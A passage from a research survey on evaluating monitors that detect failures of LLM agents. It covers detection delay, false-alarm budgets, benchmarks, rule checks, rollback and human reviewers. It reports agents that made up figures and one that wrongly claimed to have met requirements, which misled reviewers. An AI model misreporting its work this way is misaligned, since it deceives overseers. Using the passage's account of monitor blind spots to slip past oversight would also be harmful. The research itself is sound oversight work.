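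A monitor can also raise its AUC just by responding to run length. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that counting steps gave an AUC of 0.716 on customer-service tasks, because failing runs tended to be longer. Naagarajan and Streif's detector, which used the agent's internal activations, reached 0.787, but this fell to 0.679 after they removed the effect of transcript length. Total length is of limited use for a live alarm because it isn't known until the run ends. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the total number of tokens predicted failure almost as well as the full set of measurements (AUCs of 0.802 and 0.828). At a 20% false-alarm budget, however, the full monitor caught 56% of failures during the run, while a CUSUM of tokens alone caught 38%.

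AUC also doesn't show whether an alarm comes before or after onset. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* tested detectors of repetitive loops that read different layers of a small language model. The AUC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the detector reading the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before onset as the one reading the worst.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm budget is enough to reveal the problem on AFTraj-2K, but explaining it requires knowing when the alarms came. A company that saw only the 4.8% might abandon the monitor, even though it could work well on agents with longer runs.

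### New models and natural failures

The monitor depends heavily on its sample of healthy runs. Dubey calibrated it on Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks. The AUC fell to 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUC was 0.885, so Llama's failures were not unusually hard to detect.

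Other monitors have the same weakness. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the model that planned their agent's work, the false-alarm rate tripled. Naagarajan and Streif also conclude that each deployment needs its own calibration. An update can therefore make the calibration out of date just when a company wants to detect faults the update introduced. The company would need new runs that it knows to be healthy before it could trust the alarms again.

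Dubey's first test on natural failures went badly too. In 30 runs without injected faults, the agents failed 11 times. They stopped before the task was complete in seven runs, made up a count in three, and mixed unsupported material into an answer in one. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUC over all the failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, depending on the version, so it tended to rate failed runs as healthier than successful ones.

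These runs used a more random model setting than the calibration runs. But even with a calibration matched to that setting, the monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A follow-up with 55 runs was inconclusive because it produced only two possible hallucinations, and Dubey had set a minimum of ten. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they are no evidence that the results on injected faults carry over.

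### Checking the answer directly

For tasks with a checkable answer, Dubey also wrote a few fixed rules that need no training and no healthy runs. One rule adds up the figures that the tools returned and compares the result with the total in the agent's answer. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Dubey compared them with the monitor on 120 runs, in which the agent made its own mistakes:

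| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The monitor's false-alarm rate was well above the 5% budget used in the rest of the study, and meeting that budget with a stricter threshold would have lowered its recall further. If 5% of an agent's runs fail, only about one in seven of the monitor's alarms would be real at these rates.

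Dubey wrote the rules after looking at failures in these runs, so the results on them favour the rules. On 120 new runs, the unchanged rules caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.6% by Gao's formula. The rules caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight hallucinations. They also caught all 110 failures of Llama 3.1 8B without adjustment, but that model succeeded only ten times, too few to measure false alarms.

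The check on totals has about the longest detection delay a monitor can have, because it can't run until the agent states a total, normally at the end. The delay does no harm in these tasks, since a wrong answer can be held until the check runs, so an error rate is the better measure here.

Other fixed rules work during the run. One checks whether a tool's result has a form the tool could have produced. It detected 46% of the corrupted content and 44% of the loops, but none of the other injected faults. Of its 218 alarms on faulty runs, 215 came within one step of the fault's onset, and it raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs. For the faults it covers, this rule is faster and more precise than the monitor.

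Fixed rules have to fit the task. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a general-purpose set of rules that withheld suspicious answers on calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks. The rules reduced wrong answers no better than withholding the same number of answers at random.

Even a well-fitted rule can miss an error that enters early. When Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A check that compares the answer with what the tools returned would pass many of these answers, because they match a real tool result, such as the weather for the wrong city.

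### Going back to before the error

To find out what an alarm is worth, Dubey took the 55 failed runs that the fixed rules had flagged, restored each to an earlier checkpoint and let the agent continue from there. The agent got a different instruction in each version of the test:

| Instruction after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None, just a new attempt | 16% |
| Which check had failed | 45% |
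| Check the work again | 36% |
| Which check had failed, with the figures | 36% |
| Use the calculator | 28% |

Telling the agent which check had failed was the only instruction that clearly beat a new attempt after Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons. It turned 25 failed runs into successes and spoiled none of the successful ones, raising task success from 52% to 73%. It took about one extra model call per run, averaged over all 120 runs.

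The new attempt without instructions is an important control because language models are partly random, so a second try can succeed by luck. Retrying alone would have raised task success to about 60%. The remaining 13 percentage points came from telling the agent what was wrong.

A recovery rate is hard to interpret without a comparison to plain retries. Zhang and colleagues took 163 failed runs from AFTraj-2K and rolled back those where their monitor had raised an alarm. This recovered 65.6% of all 163, but they didn't test plain retries. Many of the failures came from mistakes that the researchers had inserted, so removing the mistake might often have been enough. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 natural failures of agent teams on web tasks. Restarting from the beginning, with or without feedback, fixed at most 6.9% within three attempts. Replaying the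 run up to a suspicious step and correcting the agent there fixed 20.1% in a single attempt.

Dubey's rollback test shows that an alarm can be valuable if it identifies the problem before the answer goes out. Dubey did not repeat the test with the same alarm at different delays, so the test doesn't show how much an earlier alarm would add. The improvement also came from the fixed rules, not the CUSUM monitor.

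Acting on a monitor's alarms can also do harm. When Kumar and colleagues simulated stopping their agent at every alarm, with false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the agent used 27% fewer steps, but its success rate fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. Using a stronger model to correct the agent worked better. In a live test on 70 tasks that the agent had failed before, alarms triggered the stronger model on 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Rerunning all 70 with a stronger planner also produced 23 successes.

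Dubey tested the monitor's own alarms in 25 live runs with injected faults. Retrying after an alarm fixed four of five cases of goal drift but no other type of fault. A second call to a broken tool, for example, returns the same bad result. In all five cases of looping, a rule that detects repetition stopped the agent after 10 steps. Such runs had continued for 30 steps before Dubey added the rule.

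## Benchmarks that score when the alarm comes

Benchmarks that reward early alarms are older than language-model agents. In 2015 the software company Numenta released the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a set of data streams, such as server loads and taxi rides, with labelled anomalies. It put a window around each anomaly and scored the first alarm inside it. An alarm earned about 0.99 points at the start of the window, 0.85 at the midpoint, where the anomaly lay, and nothing at the very end. Under the standard weights, a detector lost 1 point for a miss and 0.11 for a false alarm far from any window.

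Together, the windows covered about a tenth of each stream. In a stream of 4,000 readings with two anomalies, each window was 200 readings long, and an alarm 100 readings early scored better than one on time. The benchmark also combined timing, misses and false alarms into one total, in which nine false alarms lowered the score about as much as one miss, regardless of what users preferred. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later criticised the labels as well. Numenta had left several public holidays unlabelled in the taxi data, so a detector lost points for flagging them.

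Newer benchmarks involve the same choices about onset, misses and false alarms. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on the first part of a run. Zhang and colleagues ask a monitor to name the faulty step, and Huang and colleagues measure how much of the run is left at the first alert. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* looks for alarms that come before the failure.

| Benchmark | What it counts as onset | What a miss costs | Limit on false alarms |
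|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (early warning) | Nothing; it records the share of the run seen so far | Nothing directly, since it scores AUC | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | The decisive error | A lower F1 score | None, but they lower the F1 score |
| Huang and colleagues | Nothing; it counts back from the end of the run | A lead of zero | 10% of successful runs |
| *Detection Is Not Early Warning* | The first token of a repetitive loop | A lower detection rate, listed separately | 5% of healthy answers in the main results |

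### Judging a run from its first quarter

Zhao and colleagues compare what an auditor can find before, during and after a run. Before the run, the auditor sees only the agent's task and tools, and has to pick out the tools the task doesn't need. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of unneeded tools that are flagged). The best language-model judge scored 0.695, compared with 0.601 for flagging every tool.

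The middle stage uses 376 software-repair runs from SWE-Gym and 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench. Each run is cut at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length, and at each cut every method is scored by AUC on how well it ranks the failing runs above the successful ones. A method's time to detection is the first cut at which its AUC reaches 0.70.

On SWE-Gym, a method based on the dependencies between an agent's steps had an AUC of 0.742 at the 25% cut, so by this definition it detected failure at the first opportunity. A simple model that used only run size and event counts had an AUC of 0.629.

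The comparison was too easy for this result to show that the structure of an agent's work gives early warning. Failed SWE-Gym runs tend to be shorter than successful ones, and the simple model could only fit a straight-line relationship between size and failure. A model that could fit a curve reached an AUC of 0.794 at the same cut using size alone. Adding the dependencies improved the AUC by just 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.020.

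The length of each excerpt also reveals the length of the whole run. At the 25% cut, a 40-step run ends at step 10 and a 100-step run at step 25. A live monitor at step 10 has no such clue, because the agent could stop at step 12 or step 200. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that a good result at 25% is not a real-time alarm.

On tau-bench, no method reached an AUC of 0.70 at any cut, even with the whole run, so none has a time to detection. This measure doesn't distinguish a method with an AUC of 0.69 from one that performs at chance.

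Even where this time to detection exists, it describes how well a method separates a whole set of runs at a given cut. It isn't a detection delay, because it doesn't show when an alarm would have sounded in any one run, or how many alarms would have been false. Dubey's monitor on AFTraj-2K had an AUC of 0.745, which would have met the same threshold, but it caught almost nothing at a 5% budget.

### Naming the exact step

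Zhang and colleagues trained an auditor that reads an agent team's run as it happens. After each step, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the step and the agent at fault. They report that its exact-step F1 is up to 19.9% higher than that of the strongest commercial model they tested, and that its error in locating the step is about a third as large.

Exact-step F1 counts an alarm as correct only if it names the labelled step. The absolute step shift is the average distance between the named step and the labelled one. Suppose three auditors watch the same ten failed runs and ten healthy ones:

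| Auditor | Failed runs flagged | Distance from the labelled step | False alarms | Exact-step F1 | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 in six runs, 1 in one, 5 in one | 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 steps |
| B | 3 | 0 in all three | 0 | 0.46 | 0 steps |
| C | 10 | 1 in all ten | 0 | 0 | 1 step |

Auditor A raises nine alarms for ten failures, and six of the alarms point to the right step, so its precision is 6 ÷ 9 and its recall is 6 ÷ 10. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the number of alarms plus the number of failures, which here is 12 ÷ 19 = 0.63.

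An auditor names no step for a failure it misses, so the average shift in the table covers only the failures each auditor flagged. Auditor B therefore has a perfect average even though it missed seven of the ten failures. If each miss counts as a shift of 10 steps, the averages become 2.6 for A, 7 for B and 1 for C, which reverses the order. The 10 is arbitrary, as the 28 days were for outbreak detectors, but any value above two steps gives the same order here.

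F1 handles misses well but timing badly. It gives C a score of zero, the same as an auditor that never raises an alarm. If the harm builds up gradually, C is probably the most useful of the three, since it flags every failure and is off by only one step each time.

Neither score necessarily measures delay. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, an auditor that raises an alarm at step 12 may name any step up to and including 12. If it correctly names step 4, its shift is zero, but its detection delay is eight steps. To measure delay, an evaluator has to record when the alarm came as well as which step the auditor named.

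The choice of runs may also make the false-alarm rate look lower than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues kept a successful run only if it contained no invalid tool call and a language model judged that every turn stayed on course. They also discarded runs in which the agents recovered from a planted error. The collection therefore has hardly any runs in which an agent makes a mistake and then fixes it. Those runs are the hard cases for a live monitor, because the alarm correctly flags the error but stops work that would have succeeded.

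### More warning, fewer catches

Huang and colleagues built PrefixGuard to predict whether a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. The "lead" is the share of the run remaining at the first alert, and a missed failure has a lead of zero.

The choice of horizon trades recall for time. The table shows three monitors on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks with about 15 steps per run. PCA is an older statistical method that looks for unusual counts of actions. The other two, simplified versions of PrefixGuard, sort each unfinished run into one of about 15 states and raise an alarm in the riskiest states.

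| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 100% | 8.7% | 0.08 |
| PrefixGuard states, failure within 3 steps | 99.6% | 8.7% | 0.13 |
| PrefixGuard states, failure at any later point | 83.6% | 7.0% | 0.44 |

PCA misses no failures within the budget, but its alarm comes only about one step early in a 15-step run, compared with six or seven steps for the last monitor. A company that holds back an agent's work until the run ends should prefer PCA. If the agent issues refunds as it goes, the last monitor could well prevent more harm, even though it misses one failure in six.

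Because the lead is measured back from the end of the run, an alert at step 2 about a mistake at step 9 earns more credit than an alert at step 9. Every monitor also gets a longer lead when an agent struggles for a long time before failing than when it fails quickly.

A false-alarm budget can also keep a monitor from ever raising an alert. Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with a rival design that learns its states directly from the data. They trained 48 versions of the rival design, and at the 10% budget 25 of them never raised an alert on any test run. Its clearest success was on τ²-Bench, where versions limited to 16 states caught 83.7% of failures and raised false alarms on 8.8% of successful runs.

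PrefixGuard's simplified monitors raised no alarms on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. The researchers set the alarm threshold using 136 successful runs and allowed at most 12 of them to trigger an alarm. The monitors have so few states that many runs share the same score, and between 15 and 62 of the successful runs reached the riskiest state. Alarms in that state would have exceeded the limit, so the threshold had to be higher than that state's score. Every other state scored lower, so none could trigger an alarm.

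These silent monitors still ranked unfinished runs by risk nearly as well as the full version of PrefixGuard, a neural network. The network avoided the problem because it gives almost every run a different score, so a threshold can let through exactly 12 runs.

### Alarms before anything has gone wrong

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* studies a simpler failure, in which a language model repeats itself in a loop until it reaches its limit of 4,096 tokens. The onset is the first token of the first loop, when nothing has repeated yet. Each monitor's threshold allows an alarm on at most 5% of healthy answers in a calibration set.

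The main test is whether the first alarm comes before the onset. Such an alarm is the best possible result here because it leaves time to steer the model away from the loop, whereas Itkin counted it as a miss. But an early alarm could also be a false alarm in an answer that later failed, so the researchers needed to know how often that would happen by chance.

The baseline is a monitor that flags tokens at random, at a rate that fits the same budget. The results below are for Apertus 8B, one of three open models in the study. It produced 116 answers with loops. The second column of figures combines two published rates, the share of loops with any alarm and the share of those alarms that came before the loop.

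| Monitor | AUC | Loops with an alarm before onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.890 | 8% | 985 tokens after onset |
| Flags an answer when it hits the length limit | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Measures repetition in the recent text | 0.982 | 28% | 148 tokens after |
| Probe that reads the model's activations | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Same probe with extra trained layers | 0.999 | 70% | 214 tokens before |

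The random monitor has a remarkably high AUC because an answer's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Answers with loops always run to the length limit, so they have many more tokens that could score high. The monitor that waits for the length limit has an almost perfect AUC, but by the time it responds, the model has used up its whole budget on the loop.

The probes clearly beat chance on Apertus, and on Llama 3.1 8B the basic probe gave an early warning for 59% of loops. On Mistral 7B it raised an alarm on 99% of loops but did so before the onset in only about a quarter of cases. On text from unfamiliar sources, the share of its alarms that came early fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. Length alone may explain some of the probes' success. On Apertus and Llama, a loop usually starts after an answer without a loop would have ended, so a probe could score well by flagging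 long answers.

Different measures of timing can also give different results. With the extra trained layers, the Apertus probe flagged 52% of the last 256 tokens before onset, up from 19%, but the share of loops with an early first alarm rose only from 66% to 70%. An operator who stops the model at the first alarm would therefore gain very little from the additional flags.

### Disagreement about when an error began

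Measuring delay depends on knowing when the error began, and people who agree that a run failed may disagree about when it went wrong. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, human reviewers checked the verdicts of a language-model judge. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops it had reported, but accepted its estimate of when the loop began in only 74% to 92% of those cases. The start of a loop should be among the easiest to locate of any failure, because all the evidence is in the text. In Wang and colleagues' study of agents, Claude and the human annotators placed the error within one step of each other in only 59% of runs.

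Even with the complete record of a failed run, language models often disagree with human annotators about which step contained the decisive mistake. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 picked the annotators' step in 45% of runs, and repeated tests of the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave 45% to 50%. Random choice gave 12%. Some of the mismatches are surely model errors, but others may be defensible answers, and a benchmark that accepts only one step per run marks both as wrong.

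Some records contain too little information to show when an error occurred. Huang and colleagues had AI reviewers check 500 failed runs for specific problems, such as repeated repairs that didn't work. The reviewers found too little evidence to assess 147 runs, including 87 of the 125 from one set of coding tasks.

A formal definition doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step where some correct action would have made success possible. But agents are partly random, so one that solves a task on half of its attempts might well succeed if restarted from the first step. A literal reading would therefore often put the onset at step one, even though the agent did nothing wrong there. In practice, Zhang and colleagues ask language models to confirm that the chosen step contains a real and substantive error, which also requires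 judgement.

How much a disagreement about an error's onset matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose one monitor raises an alarm at step 9 and another at step 12. Their delays are 1 and 4 steps if the error began at step 8, or 4 and 7 if it began at step 5. The first monitor is three steps faster either way, so the disagreement does not affect a comparison of average delays on the same runs. It does affect the share of errors caught within three steps, because the first monitor meets that limit with the step 8 onset but not the step 5 one. If the error began at step 10, the first monitor's alarm came before it and may not count.

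One reply is to plant the faults, so that the onset is known exactly. Zhao and colleagues tried this and set five conditions that planted faults had to meet before the results could count as evidence:

- The fault corresponds to a documented type of failure.
- No trivial check can find it from the way it was planted.
- Runs with the fault otherwise resemble normal runs.
- The labels don't depend on any detector.
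- People confirm that it is a real fault.

Neither of their own two sets passed. In the first, they planted faults by altering the record of a run so that a step appeared to rely on an old version of a file. Steps in the unaltered records always rely on the latest version, so a one-line check found every planted fault. A monitor could therefore have scored perfectly on this set without learning anything about agents.

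For the second set, Zhao and colleagues changed a value in one of the agent's tool calls and rebuilt the record around it, which removed the telltale sign. But they found only 16 places to plant an outdated value, in six of 660 runs. They found 2,077 places for a second type of fault, in which a step loses information it needs, but their checks weren't powerful enough to show whether it met the first three conditions. No human had validated either set. They therefore don't count the results on either set as evidence.

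It is to their credit that they published this, and it casts some doubt on other work with planted faults, including most of Dubey's.

Another option is for annotators to label an interval by marking the last step that was clearly sound and the first that was clearly wrong. If those are steps 5 and 8, the onset was step 6, 7 or 8, and an alarm at step 10 has a delay of two to four steps. An evaluator can then check whether one monitor beats another at both ends of the range. This takes little more work than labelling a single step, and it stops small differences in delay from looking more precise than they are.

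Evaluators could also time alarms against the first irreversible effect. A database log shows when a row disappeared, and a mail server records when a message went out, so the timing is much less open to dispute. Evaluators would report the share of runs in which the alarm came before that moment, and how long before. This suits agents that act on live systems. It doesn't work for a wrong figure in a report that nobody uses for a month, and it doesn't count the benefit of an alarm that saves hours of wasted work.

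### When accuracy and timing rank monitors alike

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* compares the two kinds of ranking most directly. The researchers ranked 27 probes by AUC on one set of answers and by their flags in the last 256 tokens before onset on another set. The rank correlation was 0.33, so the two measures put about two-thirds of probe pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The ranking by early flags was much more consistent across the two sets, with a correlation of 0.94.

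The AUC in that study covers whole answers, but accuracy seems to be a better guide to timing when evaluators measure it at each point during a run. Huang and colleagues scored how well each monitor picked out the unfinished runs that were about to fail. PrefixGuard's neural network beat every older method on this measure in all 24 settings, by an average of 12 to 22 percentage points depending on the benchmark. It also had the longest average lead on all four benchmarks. This fits Itkin's results, where the AUC for individual tokens predicted much of a detector's speed. The WebArena monitors that never raised an alarm are an exception, because they still ranked unfinished runs well.

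Whether accuracy and timing rank monitors in the same order probably also depends on how much the monitors differ in ability. StepShield's four detectors ranked in the same order by both measures, but they differed widely in accuracy, and a bad enough monitor will do badly on any measure. On the repetitive loops, nearly every monitor had an AUC above 0.95, so accuracy barely distinguished them. A company could reasonably use accuracy to discard weak monitors, but to choose between two good ones it would need to know when their alarms came.

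## People reviewing agents: attention, false alarms and queues

An alarm does little good until somebody acts on it, and in many companies people also do most of the monitoring. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of agents in production or pilot use. Wang and colleagues cite its finding, based on 60 answers, that 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 developers who described how they evaluated their agent's work, 74% relied on people and 52% used a language model as a judge. At one company, the agent only recommends fixes for faults in live systems, and engineers carry them out.

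The survey ended in October 2025 and its respondents probably came largely from the researchers' own networks, so the figures may not describe current agents well. Checking every ten steps limits the detection delay to ten steps only if the reviewer recognises an error the first time they see it.

### Checks that can't expose the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people recognise such errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's first version was correct for two functions, visibly broken for two, and silently defective for two. The silent defects broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the automatic checks. Participants' code had to pass those checks before they could move on, and the researchers told them that the checks covered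 only basic functionality.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average time on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 8.7 minutes |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7.3 minutes |
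| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7.9 minutes |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 6.4 minutes |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 10.1 minutes |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6.1 minutes |

In the billing task, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

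Most participants did look further than the automatic checks, in 65 of the 71 tasks. Many of them looked in the wrong place. The 43 failures break down as follows:

- In 6, the participant ran only the automatic checks.
- In 23, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code.
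- In 5, a test exposed the defect and the participant didn't realise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect. More checking of the same kind would not have helped. If the supplied example passes whether or not the code handles refunds, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a CUSUM that received only such results would never move. However fast the reviewer works, the delay lasts until they try a test whose result depends on whether the defect is present.

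Extra time could still help if it led people to a better test. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference is probably time spent fixing and retesting the code. Across the six tasks, more time did not go with more success, since the billing task had the shortest average time and the highest success rate. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary the time available, so their study can't show whether another five minutes would have helped.

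Participants seldom suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore couldn't expect reviewers to flag which of their own approvals needed a second look.

Feedback may have helped. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

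### A shorter search that finds no more errors

Reviewers of longer tasks also have to find the error in a long record of the agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs its actions with screenshots. In the first, users asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only half of those users noticed.

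The second study compared ways to summarise the log. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they took longer with the list. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between formats. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

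For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants, all employees of a large technology company, judged four finished answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. The study's published averages imply the counts in the second and third rows:

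| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the participant found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface cut the time to find an error by about 40 seconds, or 15%, although the 95% interval is consistent with no change. It didn't help people find more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the two correct answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary log.

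Participants also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The interface's green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

A company that measured only the time taken to find errors would have counted the new interface as an improvement. Measuring recall would have shown no change, and neither measure would have revealed the misplaced confidence.

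### How much work needs a person

A company can reduce its reviewers' workload by sending them only the doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much human review different agents would need to reach the same reliability. They gave 16 agents 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and the researchers counted answers below a confidence threshold as sent to a human reviewer.

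Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, or 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right result 90% of the time, but no one reviewed these answers. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers succeeded on only 68% of the cases sent to them, while GPT-5.4 would need them to succeed on 80.5%. Given the two user studies above, a company should measure its reviewers' success rate before relying on it.

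The amount of review needed for a single target is also a rough guide, because some agents state only a few different confidence levels, which leaves few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of its answers and MiniMax only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available threshold was much stricter than the target required.

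If nobody uses an answer until someone has reviewed it, the error rate matters more than the detection delay. The amount of review still affects timing, because every extra case lengthens the reviewers' queue.

### Lapses of attention and ignored alarms

Long before AI agents, researchers found that people monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem as an irony of automation. When a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and knows less about its current state, and so is less prepared when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing happens to people who oversee agents.

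Dissanayake and colleagues found direct but at most suggestive evidence that attention can lapse quickly. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and across the whole study participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% and 39%).

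If the drop is real, the study probably overstates how well people would do at work. Two-thirds of the study's tasks contained a defect. The invoice agent fails only 2% of its tasks when healthy, so the last task its reviewer saw would nearly always have been a success.

Too many alarms can also wear down attention, as hospitals have found. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and that over 80% require no action. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites estimates that 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false, and reports that nurses ignore alarms or wrongly turn them off.

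*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. Slower responses are another danger, so Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed how nurses reacted to critical alarms in a neonatal unit for *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*. The hospital figures show that a system can raise an alarm on time and still fail because nobody responds, but they don't separate neglect caused by false alarms from neglect with other causes, such as a shortage of staff.

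### A more sensitive monitor can slow the response

Even a reviewer who never loses concentration can fall behind. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take one step a minute, and a single reviewer clears an average of 12 alerts an hour. With an ARL of 10,000 steps, the agents' 60,000 steps an hour produce 6 false alarms. The standard formula for a queue of this kind gives the average time from an alert to a verdict:

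average wait = 1 ÷ (reviews per hour − alerts per hour) = 1 ÷ (12 − 6) hours = 10 minutes

The wait includes the review itself, which takes five minutes on average.

The company then makes the monitor more sensitive in order to catch errors sooner, and the ARL falls to 5,455 steps. The monitor now raises 11 false alarms an hour. The reviewer can still just keep up, but the average wait rises to 1 ÷ (12 − 11) hours, or 60 minutes.

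To see what the company gains, suppose that each step after onset supplies 0.1 nats of evidence. The formula from the invoice example, ln(ARL) ÷ information rate, then gives these delays:

| ARL | False alarms per hour | Detection delay | Wait for a verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps | 3 | 99 minutes | 7 minutes | 106 minutes |
| 10,000 steps | 6 | 92 minutes | 10 minutes | 102 minutes |
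| 6,667 steps | 9 | 88 minutes | 20 minutes | 108 minutes |
| 5,455 steps | 11 | 86 minutes | 60 minutes | 146 minutes |
| 5,000 steps | 12 | 85 minutes | grows without limit | – |

The more sensitive setting shortens detection by about 6 minutes but adds 50 minutes of waiting. Here, an ARL of 10,000 steps gives the shortest total delay. A company that compared monitors by detection delay alone would choose a worse setting, unless it had set its false-alarm budget to account for the reviewer's capacity.

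The calculation assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random, and that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that the reviewer takes alerts in order, without breaks, and doesn't rush when the queue is long, and that real errors are too rare to add much to the queue. If every review took exactly five minutes, the waits would be 7.5 and 32.5 minutes, so the sensitive setting would still be worse. Bursts of alerts, for example after a shared tool breaks, would make the waits longer.

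A weaker signal could reverse the result. At 0.01 nats per step, the sensitive setting would shorten the detection delay by about 61 minutes and add the same 50 minutes of waiting. Adding a second reviewer would also change the result, by cutting the 60-minute wait to about 6 minutes.

The queue formula doesn't account for how alerts affect the reviewer's judgement. If one agent goes wrong every ten hours, 60 of every 61 alerts are false at the lower setting and 110 of every 111 at the higher one. Both rates are within the range that hospitals report. A reviewer used to so many false alerts may open a real one promptly but dismiss it, much as staff judged an alert harmless in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

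### Whether people can keep up

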